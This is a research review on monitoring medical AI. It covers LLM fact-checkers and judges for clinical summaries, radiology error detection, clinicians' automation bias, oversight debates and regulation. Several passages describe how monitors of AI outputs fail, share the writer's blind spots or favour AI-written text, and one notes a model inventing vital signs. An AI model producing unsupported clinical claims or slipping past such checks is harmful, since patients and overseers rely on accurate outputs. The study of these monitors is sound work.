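In one example, an AI-written summary stated that doctors had intubated a patient because of worsening septic shock. VeriFact retrieved nursing notes showing that the intubation was for a procedure and labeled the claim "not supported". It labeled 27 of the summary's 30 claims "supported", so a doctor using these labels would have three claims to look up.

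The test used the records of 100 patients from a public database of intensive care stays. For each patient, the team took a clinician's summary and had a language model write another. The team drew 13,290 statements from the summaries, some single claims and others whole sentences. Three clinicians labeled each statement, which took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label. A majority vote decided the final label, and other physicians settled the disagreements. PhysioNet's *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026) provides the labeled statements, so other teams can test their own checkers on them.

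| Statements from AI-written summaries | VeriFact's agreement with the final label | Clinicians' agreement with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |

On single claims, VeriFact and the clinicians did about equally well. Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, but they compare the 92.7% with the 88.5%, and those figures describe different kinds of statement. The comparison also favors VeriFact because several clinicians settled the final label together, and an individual clinician would probably agree with that label more often than with one other clinician.

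Most statements in the AI-written summaries were correct, but clinicians agreed much less often on the doubtful ones. On single claims that at least one clinician had marked "not supported", pairs of clinicians agreed only 34% of the time, close to the 33% expected if they had split two to one on every such claim. One changed vote could therefore have reversed the ground truth for many of the possible errors.

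VeriFact did worse on human-written summaries, partly because the writers knew things that were not in the available notes. Even after the team combined "not supported" and "not addressed" into one label, agreement was only about 79%. Chung and colleagues expect a similar drop when a doctor edits an AI draft and adds information from the bedside. The checker would then flag some of the doctor's correct additions.

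VeriFact cannot detect omissions, and it treats the record as true. If someone copied an outdated diagnosis from note to note, VeriFact would label the same mistake in a summary "supported". The first step can also introduce errors. In one case, the language model turned a sentence that listed several tests and several negative findings into the claim that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eyes.

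### Scoring the whole document

A language model can also score a document against a rubric of criteria that clinicians have defined. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the PDSQI-9, a rubric for AI-written summaries of patient records. Eight of its nine criteria use a scale from 1 to 5, including whether the summary is accurate, thorough, well organized and useful to the reader. The ninth is a yes-or-no question about stigmatizing language. The "thorough" criterion covers omissions, which VeriFact can't detect.

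The language model scored each summary using the patient's notes, the rubric and the specialty of the doctor who would read the summary. Seven physicians had scored 200 summaries for an earlier study, and the team used 160 of these to develop the method and 40 to test it. Intraclass correlation measures how consistently raters score the same items, with 1 being perfect. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the physicians, compared with 0.867 among the physicians themselves.

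Each evaluation took the model 22 seconds and cost about five cents, while a physician needed about ten minutes. But the reported correlation was based on the median of seven runs, so a hospital that wanted the same reliability would spend about two and a half minutes and 35 cents on each summary.

The version of the correlation that Croxford and colleagues used ignores any constant difference between raters, so it would still be 1 if a model scored every summary exactly one point too high. This matters because o3-mini's scores usually matched the physicians' or were a point higher. A score also doesn't show where the problem is, so a doctor who sees "accurate: 3 out of 5" still has to find the wrong sentence.

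Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) report a less favorable result in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*. They tested six language models with freely available weights on German documents from a university hospital. For summaries of medical reports, the models scored between 0.62 and 0.87 on a standard measure of agreement with the experts, where 1 is perfect. But when one of the best-performing models replaced the experts, 57.2% of the ratings on the two scored datasets changed. For report summaries, the model's accuracy scores were too high far more often than too low.

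Pakull and colleagues also had the models look for errors in letters to cancer patients. The best model at this task missed 10% of the major or critical errors (plausible range 5% to 18%) and raised many false alarms. The worst missed 87%. They conclude that such models could select documents for expert review but should not replace the experts. Newer or commercial models might do better, but a hospital would have to test them on its own documents to find out.

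### Whether the writer and the checker share blind spots

In the VeriFact test, the same Llama model wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged the claims. A model that misreads an ambiguous note while writing may misread it again while checking. Using a model from another developer may not solve this, because different language models often make the same mistakes. Comparing claims with the record should still help catch wholly invented claims, since the record will contain nothing to support them.

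Pakull and colleagues found that all six language models in their study favored AI-written text. When experts compared two discharge summaries for the same patient, they preferred the human-written one 84.6% of the time and the AI-written one 7.4% of the time. The model the team chose to replace the experts preferred the AI-written one 33.7% of the time. Qwen3, which had written the AI-written summaries, favored AI-written text less than some of the other models did, so the cause is probably a general preference for the style of AI writing.

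Croxford and colleagues found no sign that models favored their own summaries. GPT-4o gave its own summaries lower scores than another model, Mixtral, did, but Mixtral scored leniently in general, so this is weak evidence that GPT-4o scored its own summaries harshly. When several copies of o3-mini discussed each summary before agreeing on a score, the correlation with physicians' scores fell to 0.768. In one case, two copies agreed on a 5 for organization, while the physicians' median score and the score from o3-mini working alone were both 3.

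Favoring a style is different from overlooking a factual error. A direct test would collect a model's factual errors and compare how many the same model and an unrelated one miss. None of these studies did that, so the objection remains plausible but its practical importance is unknown.

### Finding errors in radiology reports

Much larger tests of language models as checkers have used radiology reports written by people. They therefore measure how well a model can find errors in clinical text, but not how well it would find errors made by an AI writer.

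The most favorable result comes from two hospitals in Yunnan, China. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, compared five models on 10,000 reports and then ran the best one, Qwen3, on all 95,582 reports from the first hospital. Two senior radiologists had identified errors in 4.6% of them. Qwen3 flagged 99% of the reports with errors, and 90% of its flags were correct. Its balanced accuracy, which gives rare and common categories equal weight, was 0.98 at the first hospital and 0.94 on 44,839 reports from the second.

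The radiologists counted only errors visible in the text, such as a fracture that appears in the findings but not in the conclusion, or a measurement in centimeters instead of millimeters. These errors included misspellings and misnumbered conclusions. The radiologists did not grade severity, so the 90% does not show how many of the flags would matter to a patient.

In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) obtained much worse results. They took 256 reports and made four copies of each, with a different type of error in each copy. GPT-4.1 detected 66.5% of the 1,024 errors and Llama 3.3 detected 54.0%. The counts below combine the study's CT, MRI and X-ray results.

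| Type of inserted error | Detected by GPT-4.1 (of 256) | Detected by Llama 3.3 (of 256) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong anatomical location or side | 174 (68%) | 134 (52%) |
| Physiologically impossible finding | 106 (41%) | 79 (31%) |
| Contradictory diagnosis | 202 (79%) | 171 (67%) |
| Inappropriate recommendation | 199 (78%) | 169 (66%) |

One impossible finding was "metal calcifications" in the brain, which any radiologist would notice. The test included no error-free reports, so it did not measure false alarms, and a model that flagged every report would have scored 100%.

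### Why the results conflict

The two studies used different errors, instructions and models. The Yunnan errors had occurred in everyday work and included many slips that a careful proofreader could find. The other team designed its errors to have clinical consequences, and some required medical knowledge to detect. It also gave the models an instruction with no examples or medical context, to measure their basic ability.

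Models find errors more accurately when the prompt tells them what to check. *RadCoT* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,200 reports containing 1,170 errors that a Beijing hospital had recorded during its quality checks. The prompt told the models to check anatomy, measurements, consistency between sections, agreement between the findings and the conclusion, completeness, and terminology, in that order. The average share of errors detected rose from 75% with a simple prompt to 83%, and the share of flags that were correct rose from 80% to 88%.

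Llama 3.3, one of the seven models, detected 88% of the errors with this prompt. With a general instruction to reason step by step, it still detected 85%, far more than its 54% on the inserted errors, so the radiology-specific instructions added only about three percentage points. The rest of the difference probably came from the kinds of error and from telling the model to reason before answering.

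The choice of model also affects how many errors are detected. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, gave eight models the same detailed prompt and tested them on 1,431 real errors. GPT-4 detected 65% and DeepSeek-R1 89%. On a separate set of 200 reports, half of them without errors, DeepSeek-R1 detected 83% of the errors, while senior radiologists detected 78% and junior ones 80%. DeepSeek-R1 also wrongly flagged 3% of the error-free reports.

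DeepSeek-R1 may have had an advantage in this comparison, because the team had used it to look for errors the first human annotator missed. A senior radiologist reviewed its suggestions, but errors that DeepSeek-R1 could find were still more likely to enter the ground truth than errors that only another model could find.

### How many flags would be right

Suppose a checker flags 90% of documents with a serious error and correctly passes 95% of the others, and 2% of documents contain such an error. The share of its flags that are right is

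(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27

or about 27%. The table shows how this share changes with the error rate.

| Documents with a serious error | Errors flagged per 1,000 documents | Errors missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 8% |
| 2% | 18 | 2 | 49 | 27% |
| 10% | 90 | 10 | 45 | 67% |

If 2% of documents contain errors, even a checker that caught every error would be right in only 29% of its flags. Reducing false alarms from 5% of correct documents to 1% would raise that share to 65%. A hospital choosing between two checkers should therefore look closely at how often each one flags correct documents.

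This is harder for a checker that examines each claim. If it flags 1% of correct claims, and these errors are independent, 26% of error-free documents with 30 claims will receive at least one flag. To keep that share at 5%, it would have to flag fewer than two correct claims in 1,000. Highlighting the doubtful claims in each document may be more practical than labeling whole documents as suspicious.

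Kim, Lee and colleagues observed this problem in 1,000 ordinary radiology reports (*Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*). With a single prompt, OpenAI's o3 flagged 191 reports, and only 12 of the flags (6.3%) were correct. In one false alarm, o3 flagged normal vessels in the chest and a compressed vein in the abdomen as a contradiction.

The team then divided the work into three steps. A small model removed headers and other irrelevant text, o3 listed possible errors, and a second o3 prompt rechecked each one. This version flagged 88 reports, and 14 of the flags (15.9%) were right. A radiologist's review would cost about $417 per 1,000 reports instead of $905, at one minute per flagged report and the study's assumed rate of pay. The models cost less than $10 with either method. The reviewers examined only flagged reports, so the number of missed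 errors is unknown.

Qwen3's flags were right much more often partly because errors were more common in Yunnan, but also because Qwen3 wrongly flagged only about 0.5% of correct reports, compared with about 7.5% for the three-step method. At Qwen3's rate, more than 70% of its flags would have been right even if only 1.4% of reports had contained errors. Some of the difference may also come from Wang and colleagues' broader definition of an error, under which a flag on a misspelling counted as correct.

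### Closer to live use

Most of these tests used stored documents, and no clinician acted on the flags. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* describes a test on real exchanges in which an AI answered patients' questions about surgery. The checker agreed with physicians on 93.1% of its classifications. This is encouraging, but it does not show whether acting on the flags would prevent harm. Hospitals may also be using checkers without publishing the results. Evidence on AI hallucinations in medicine more broadly is also limited. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* reviewed 21 sources, and only five of them were empirical studies.

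Several hospitals in Taiwan use a language model to write nursing handover notes, and a nurse must review, correct and confirm each one, according to *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*. During development, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the record. The team tightened the instructions but considered the remaining risk unacceptable. It stopped using the model for vital signs and had the software display the recorded values directly, so nurses no longer have to check whether those values were made up.

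## Experiments on how clinicians respond to warnings and reassurance

Experiments suggest that clinicians would correct only some of the errors a monitor flags, whereas the Stanford test of the Ensembled Monitoring Model assumed that radiologists would correct all of them. Low confidence scores make clinicians more cautious, and withholding a wrong prediction avoids part of the harm of showing it. But clinicians still accept many wrong outputs that come with a warning, and they can overlook a disease when the AI gives no prediction about it. Most of the experiments varied what the primary model displayed, so they are only indirect evidence of how clinicians would respond to a separate monitor.

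### Wrong outputs without a warning

Monitors miss many errors, so clinicians will often see a wrong output without a flag. For a study published in *Radiology* in July 2026, radiologists read 60 mammograms with and without AI. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) states that the AI missed a cancer in 14 cases and reported a false finding in another 14. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers' median sensitivity for the cancers the AI missed fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that the readers also spent less time looking at these cases, so the AI's reassurance may have led them to stop searching before they found anything that contradicted it.

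The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues found a similar effect in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
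|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong AI results cause both missed abnormalities and false positives. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer on chest X-rays, radiologists missed 2.7% of abnormal cases without AI. When the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, they missed between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on how the study handled the AI results. When it wrongly reported an abnormality, their false-positive rate rose from 51.4% to at least 80.5%.

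A wrong AI output can also change a patient's care without changing how the clinician classifies the image. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents on breast images with wrong AI risk estimates. The residents changed the patient's management to follow the AI in 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly. A program that compared only their classification with the AI result would not detect these changes.

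Rejecting an accurate model is also harmful. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a 2026 study of ear examinations, compared clinicians' diagnoses before and after they saw the AI's result. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They switched to the AI's answer in 395 of these and were correct in 96% of those cases. When they rejected the AI's answer, they were correct only 32% of the time. Across all assessments, clinicians corrected 384 initial errors after seeing the AI's result and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. A warning that made them distrust this model in general would have done harm, so a useful warning has to target the predictions that are likely to be wrong.

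### Confidence scores and explanations

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) tested confidence scores on 28 US clinicians, about 60% of them radiologists. The clinicians classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, first alone and then with an AI that was 81% accurate overall. In later rounds, the AI also showed probabilities and marked the suspected tumor.

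Low confidence scores made clinicians trust the AI less, agree with it less and take longer, as a warning should. High scores increased trust but lowered diagnostic accuracy, because clinicians relied on the AI too much. The design may have encouraged this, since clinicians entered their own diagnosis only if they disagreed with the AI's. The study was also small, and every participant saw the displays in the same order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison between displays.

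Showing clinicians an uncertainty score does not always stop them from accepting wrong predictions. In a small user study in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), experts saw a score with each prediction and still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. With so few responses, the true rate could plausibly be from 23% to 59%. Some of the wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores, so the display was misleading.

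Explanations have had mixed results. In an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, a University of Michigan team asked clinicians to assess written patient cases and found that explanations did not protect them from a biased model. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes a later pilot study for the UK medicines regulator. Explanations of individual predictions made clinicians more accurate overall, but some clinicians relied on the AI too much. Explaining the uncertainty instead of the prediction may work better. In the 2026 user study, such explanations raised experts' confidence in correct predictions with low uncertainty and lowered it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. In both cases, the uncertainty score already indicated correctly whether to trust the prediction.

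If a hospital introduces flags, radiologists may treat the lack of one as reassurance, and even a small effect could outweigh the benefit. At 5% prevalence, the detector would miss 20 bleeds in every 1,000 scans, and the Stanford monitor would flag about 4 of them. Suppose radiologists would find 86% of the 20 without a monitor, which is the share of all bleeds that first readers found in Stockholm. If the flags led them to find all 4 flagged bleeds, the gain would be about 0.56 bleeds per 1,000 scans. That gain would disappear if the lack of a flag made radiologists 3.5 percentage points less likely to find each of the other 16. In the 2026 mammography study, wrong reassurance lowered sensitivity by 32 points. A missing flag is a weaker signal than an AI's explicit "no finding", but an effect about a ninth as large would cancel the gain.

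### Showing a doubtful prediction or withholding it

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) compared the options directly, but with 198 members of the public rather than clinicians. Participants judged whether wildlife photographs contained an animal. Each person saw 80 photographs on which the AI was unsure, 20 with each of four displays. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right on half of them. The approximate figures below are calculated from the averages the study reports.

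| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A message that the AI had deferred to them | 61.9% |
| The same message and the AI's prediction | about 59% |
| Neither | 58.4% |
| The AI's prediction alone | about 56.5% |

Participants did best when they were told that the AI was unsure but did not see its answer. Bondi and colleagues suggest that this message made people concentrate harder. Without the message, seeing the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. Participants already tended to agree with the AI on the photographs it got right, so seeing its answer could improve their accuracy less.

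If those two effects stayed the same, showing the predictions would help on average once more than 63% of them were right. The predictions that confidence-based monitors withhold may be right about that often. In the brain MRI study in which a monitor withheld the least certain 5% of scans, the model was right on about 64% of them. Whether to withhold predictions therefore depends partly on how many of them are right.

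*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), the Michigan team's follow-up to its *JAMA* experiment, tested withholding some AI predictions from clinicians. The team recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each reviewed nine cases of acute respiratory failure based on real patients and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none.

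The clinicians treated the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the team randomly assigned the clinicians to see either all the AI's predictions or "the model defers to you" in place of some of them. The study used the known diagnoses to select which predictions to withhold, so the selection included every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. The results below cover the conditions whose predictions the study had selected for withholding.

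| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment not given when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra missed treatment. Before starting, clinicians had to confirm they understood that a deferral did not mean the patient was free of the disease. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have read a deferral that way, or focused on the conditions for which they could see a prediction. They add that missed treatment may be the more harmful error in these patients.

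The problem occurred mostly among the 181 clinicians who had not used such tools before. Their rate of missed treatment was 13 percentage points higher than without AI, compared with 2 points higher for the 78 who had used them. Training might therefore help, but the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians, and the study was too small for a formal comparison.

Jabbour and colleagues did not test showing a doubtful prediction with a warning, so their experiment does not settle whether that is better for clinicians than withholding it. It does show that a hospital cannot assume that, when the AI abstains, clinicians will work as they did before it arrived. Evaluations of learned deferral that use clinicians' past decisions make this assumption. For a product that reports several findings, it might be safer to name the withheld condition in the message and ask the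 clinician to assess it.

### False alarms and attention

Frequent false alarms probably make clinicians pay less attention to flags, but there is little direct evidence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found that some clinicians accepted wrong recommendations while others dismissed alerts. In some of the studies, clinicians' trust in the AI fell sharply after they saw it make an error, even though it was performing as well as expected. None of the confidence and deferral experiments above varied the rate of false alarms, and none lasted long enough to measure fatigue.

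More accurate models could make the problem worse. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI rarely makes errors, and miss the few that occur. When errors are rare, a larger share of a monitor's flags are also false alarms, which gives clinicians a reason to ignore the flags too.

Inattention can also cancel the benefit of a more sensitive monitor. At 5% prevalence, the Stanford monitor's original setting would flag 18 "no bleed" outputs per 1,000 scans. The more sensitive setting would flag 429, including four times as many missed bleeds. If radiologists checked every flag at the original setting, they would find more bleeds at the sensitive setting only by checking over a quarter of its flags, or more than 107 per 1,000 scans.

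The number of alerts each person receives may matter as much as the share that are correct. The nurses at UC San Diego took most COMPOSER alerts seriously even though only about a quarter were correct, but each nurse received fewer than two a month. A radiologist who reads 100 scans a day would see about two flags a day from the Stanford monitor at its original setting, so the nurses' response may not predict how radiologists would respond.

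### The dispute over the clinician in the loop

Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, argues with colleagues in *The BMJ* that relying on clinicians to catch an AI's errors is a flawed safeguard. Their example is a thyroid nodule that a doctor considers a harmless cyst and an AI marks as highly suspicious. The argument has four premises:

1. Regulators and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them, which makes clinicians the final guarantors of safety.
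2. This works only if clinicians can care for patients and reliably detect the AI's errors at the same time.
3. Clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention, and they cannot see how a black-box model reached its output.
4. Overriding the AI takes documentation and justification, and exposes the clinician to liability if the AI was right.

They conclude that review by clinicians cannot serve as a failsafe and that relying on it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

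The experiments are good evidence for doubting that clinicians can reliably detect errors. They are weaker evidence about workload, because they did not compare rushed clinicians with unhurried ones. The argument also does not show that clinicians' review is useless. Even when the AI wrongly reassured them, readers in the 2026 mammography study found 39% of the cancers it had missed. That is far too few for a failsafe, but without any review, none of the missed cancers would have been detected at that point.

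Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) had already warned against relying on human watchfulness in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*. In *Who's really in the loop?*, published in the *Lancet*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue that time pressure and automation bias often reduce oversight to cursory approval. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, effective oversight requires clinicians to know the system, have time to assess its outputs, have the authority to challenge them and be able to intervene.

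One reply is that selective flags would reduce the load, because clinicians who scrutinize only a few outputs can spend longer on each. A Dutch study of mammography screening by Verboom and colleagues, summarized by HealthDay (2025), supports this. When the AI's prediction was confident, it decided alone whether to recall the woman, and two radiologists read the other mammograms. The study found that this could reduce radiologists' workload while maintaining performance.

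But the workload fell because radiologists no longer read the cases where the AI was confident. In a hospital where they still read every scan, flags add work, although they may direct attention to the right cases. Relying on selective flags also requires a monitor that finds most of the errors, and the Stanford monitor flagged only about one in five. Selective flags therefore partly address the lack of time, but they do not ensure that clinicians will catch the AI's errors.

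*Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes a different response, proposed by the legal scholar Nicholson Price. He wants hospitals to give clinicians a limited, clearly defined role in oversight in the short term, and he wants medical AI that works safely without constant supervision in the long term. An automated monitor could contribute to both goals, but the long-term one would require much stronger evidence, because no clinician would be there to catch the errors the monitor missed.

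### How mock jurors judge an override

Radiologists who override an AI may worry about a lawsuit even when they are right about the scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in *NEJM AI* in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and the information they received about the AI varied. Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026) provides the exact figure for the third row.

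| Brain bleed case | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | about 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | about 50% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and jurors knew how often its negative results were wrong | about 33% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Telling jurors the AI's error rate made them more lenient toward radiologists who had disagreed with it.

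The same group then tested whether the radiologist's workflow affected jurors' verdicts. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors read about a bleed that the AI had found and the radiologist had rejected. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI result, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. The difference was about 22 percentage points, with a plausible range of 11 to 33. The experiment does not show whether the second reading influenced jurors or only the fact that the first was done without the AI. AJMC (2026) adds that the double reading might not help when the AI misses the abnormality.

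None of these experiments included a monitor's flag, but they suggest how jurors might react to one. A record that a radiologist ignored a red flag on a missed bleed would probably count against the radiologist, much as an AI's correct finding does. A green signal might help the defense. Jurors might be more forgiving of an ignored flag if they knew that, at 5% prevalence, about four in five of the Stanford monitor's flags on "no bleed" outputs would be false alarms. A hospital that stores flags should therefore also record how often they are wrong.

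Recorded flags could also change what radiologists do. *Radiologist burnout* says that some institutions already keep permanent records of AI findings on images. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, a co-author of the juror studies, says that radiologists are under pressure to agree with an AI because a wrong override can be used against them. They may order extra scans to protect themselves, at the patient's expense. They may also agree with the AI more often in their reports, which would make those reports less useful for checking it.

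Reading each scan first without the AI would address both problems, but it takes time. Mock jurors are only a rough guide to real cases, most of which settle out of court. In these experiments, the jurors read a short account, heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate, and they already knew that the radiologist had been wrong.

### From the test room to the ward

The AI is wrong much more often in these experiments than in ordinary care. It was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms in the 2026 study, while the Würzburg bleed detector was wrong on 4.1% of scans. Participants who see many errors may become suspicious, so automation bias could be stronger in practice, where errors are rare. Time pressure and interruptions could also increase it. On the other hand, clinicians on a ward are responsible for a real patient, whom they can examine again, and they can order another test or ask a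 colleague. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, which found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI, acknowledges that its participants lacked much of the information available in practice.

Short experiments also cannot show how clinicians' habits change over months. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied nearly 400 radiologists in routine care and found that they rejected fewer of an AI's findings in the second year, but could not tell from the data whether this was a mistake. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) calls for more realistic evaluations than experiments that measure only whether clinicians follow the AI.

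A hospital network could run such an evaluation by calculating flags for every scan and displaying them for a random half. Readers who did not know the AI result or the original report would decide whether each flagged scan showed a bleed. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 86% to 95% in the share of flagged bleeds that radiologists found, the trial would need about 330 flagged bleeds that the detector had missed. If the trial used the Stanford monitor and 5% of scans showed a bleed, that would take more than 80,000 scans. Few hospitals have that many, but the 37 practices that Rohren and colleagues studied produced four times as many in six months. The trial would also need to compare how many unflagged bleeds radiologists missed with and without the flags displayed, to detect any false reassurance.

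## What laws and official guidance require, and what a check can supply

US, European and British rules do not appear to require hospitals to check every AI output automatically. They require or recommend records, human oversight and monitoring of performance over time. Checking individual predictions can help with all three but is not enough for any of them alone. The European Union's AI Act sets the most detailed duties, but most of them will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

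### United States: plans for manufacturers

The FDA mainly oversees manufacturers, so its AI guidance addresses companies' plans more than hospitals' daily work. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices covers a product's whole life, from design to use. The draft recommends that manufacturers describe their monitoring plans when they apply for authorization if they rely on monitoring to control a risk.

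In September 2025, the FDA requested public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including which performance measures and data sources to use, which signals should trigger a closer look, and how clinicians' behavior affects the results. The request created no new duties. The share of predictions that a monitor flags could serve as a signal for closer review, and a hospital could calculate it without waiting for diagnoses. It could not replace a measure of accuracy, which requires cases with ground truth.

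The FDA has also asked for feedback on devices that use generative AI, and a group of Stanford scholars responded in October 2026. The agency is therefore probably still developing its approach to products that write clinical text.

### When a monitor may itself be a device

Federal law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's guidance of January 2026 explains how the agency interprets the exemption, which has four conditions:

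1. The software does not analyze medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or sensors.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

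The Stanford monitor fails the first condition because its five networks analyze head CTs. It might also fail the fourth, since the radiologist sees a color but not the reasons for it. A company that sold such a monitor to advise radiologists about individual patients would therefore probably need FDA authorization.

A program that compares signed reports with AI results uses only text, so it has a better chance of meeting the conditions. If a hospital uses the program only to measure a product's accuracy, the program may not be a device, because it isn't meant to affect patient care. It is harder to argue that it isn't a device once a mismatch prompts a radiologist to reopen a scan. A text checker such as VeriFact shows the facts behind each label, which should help it meet the fourth condition. COMPOSER's "indeterminate" result is part of the primary model, so a regulator would presumably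 assess the two together.

These are inferences from the conditions, not FDA decisions. If monitors need authorization, the FDA will have to decide what counts as good performance. A monitor that flags few errors could still be useful if it raises almost no false alarms, while one that flags most errors could be useless because radiologists ignore it.

### Accreditation, registries and research programs

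US hospitals get most of their guidance on monitoring AI from voluntary programs. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and companies. Its recommendations include continuing quality monitoring and confidential reporting of safety events. A hospital could follow this guidance without a real-time check by comparing a sample of reports with AI results each quarter.

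The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs a registry called Assess-AI, which compares AI results with information from radiologists' reports and lets hospitals compare their results with those of other hospitals. This helps small departments, which have too few cases to detect a decline alone. But as with other comparisons with reports, the radiologist may have seen the AI result first, which weakens the comparison. The ACR is also developing an accreditation process for AI in radiology, according to Fang and colleagues.

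ARPA-H, a US government health research agency, funds a program called PRECISE-AI to develop tools that detect when a clinical AI model is losing accuracy, find the cause and correct it. The program also covers ways to tell clinicians how uncertain a model is, which is closer to checking individual predictions. It is a research program and places no duties on hospitals.

### United Kingdom: testing monitors with the regulator

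The UK's medicines regulator runs the AI Airlock, in which companies test AI medical devices under its supervision and help identify gaps in the rules. One of the pilot projects was FAMOS, the monitoring service that tracked agreement between radiologists and AI on chest X-rays at two hospital trusts. FAMOS produces statistics over many patients, so it could help a manufacturer detect drift but would not warn a radiologist about a particular X-ray.

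The Airlock lets the regulator see how monitoring tools behave in practice before writing requirements for them. Taking part is not approval, and a hospital should not treat it as evidence that a tool works.

### When the European duties apply

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its strictest duties on AI systems it classifies as high-risk. An AI medical device is generally high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, this covers all devices in classes IIa, IIb and III, but not the simplest ones in class I. Devices a hospital makes for its own use are not high-risk unless an outside body assesses them.

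*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed many of the dates, so guides that give hospitals an August 2026 compliance deadline are out of date. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended articles.

| Date | What applies or is due |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Duty to support staff's understanding of AI (reworded in July 2026) |
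| July 27, 2026 | Amendments took effect |
| August 1, 2027 | Guidelines on meeting the AI Act and device law together |
| August 2, 2027 | Decision on which duties to limit where device law already gives equal protection |
| September 2, 2027 | Guidance and a template for manufacturers' monitoring plans |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for medical devices, including logging, human oversight and hospitals' duties |
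| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

Article 72, on monitoring after sale, is outside the postponed chapter and formally applied from August 2, 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify medical devices as high-risk do not apply until 2028, so it probably has little effect on these products before then. Manufacturers still have to monitor their products under device law.

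Many products will be exempt even after August 2028. If a manufacturer has sold at least one unit of a model by then, it can keep selling that model without meeting the Act's high-risk duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. The exemption also covers users, so a hospital could run an older bleed detector for years without meeting them. The exemption ends in 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may include some products for public hospitals.

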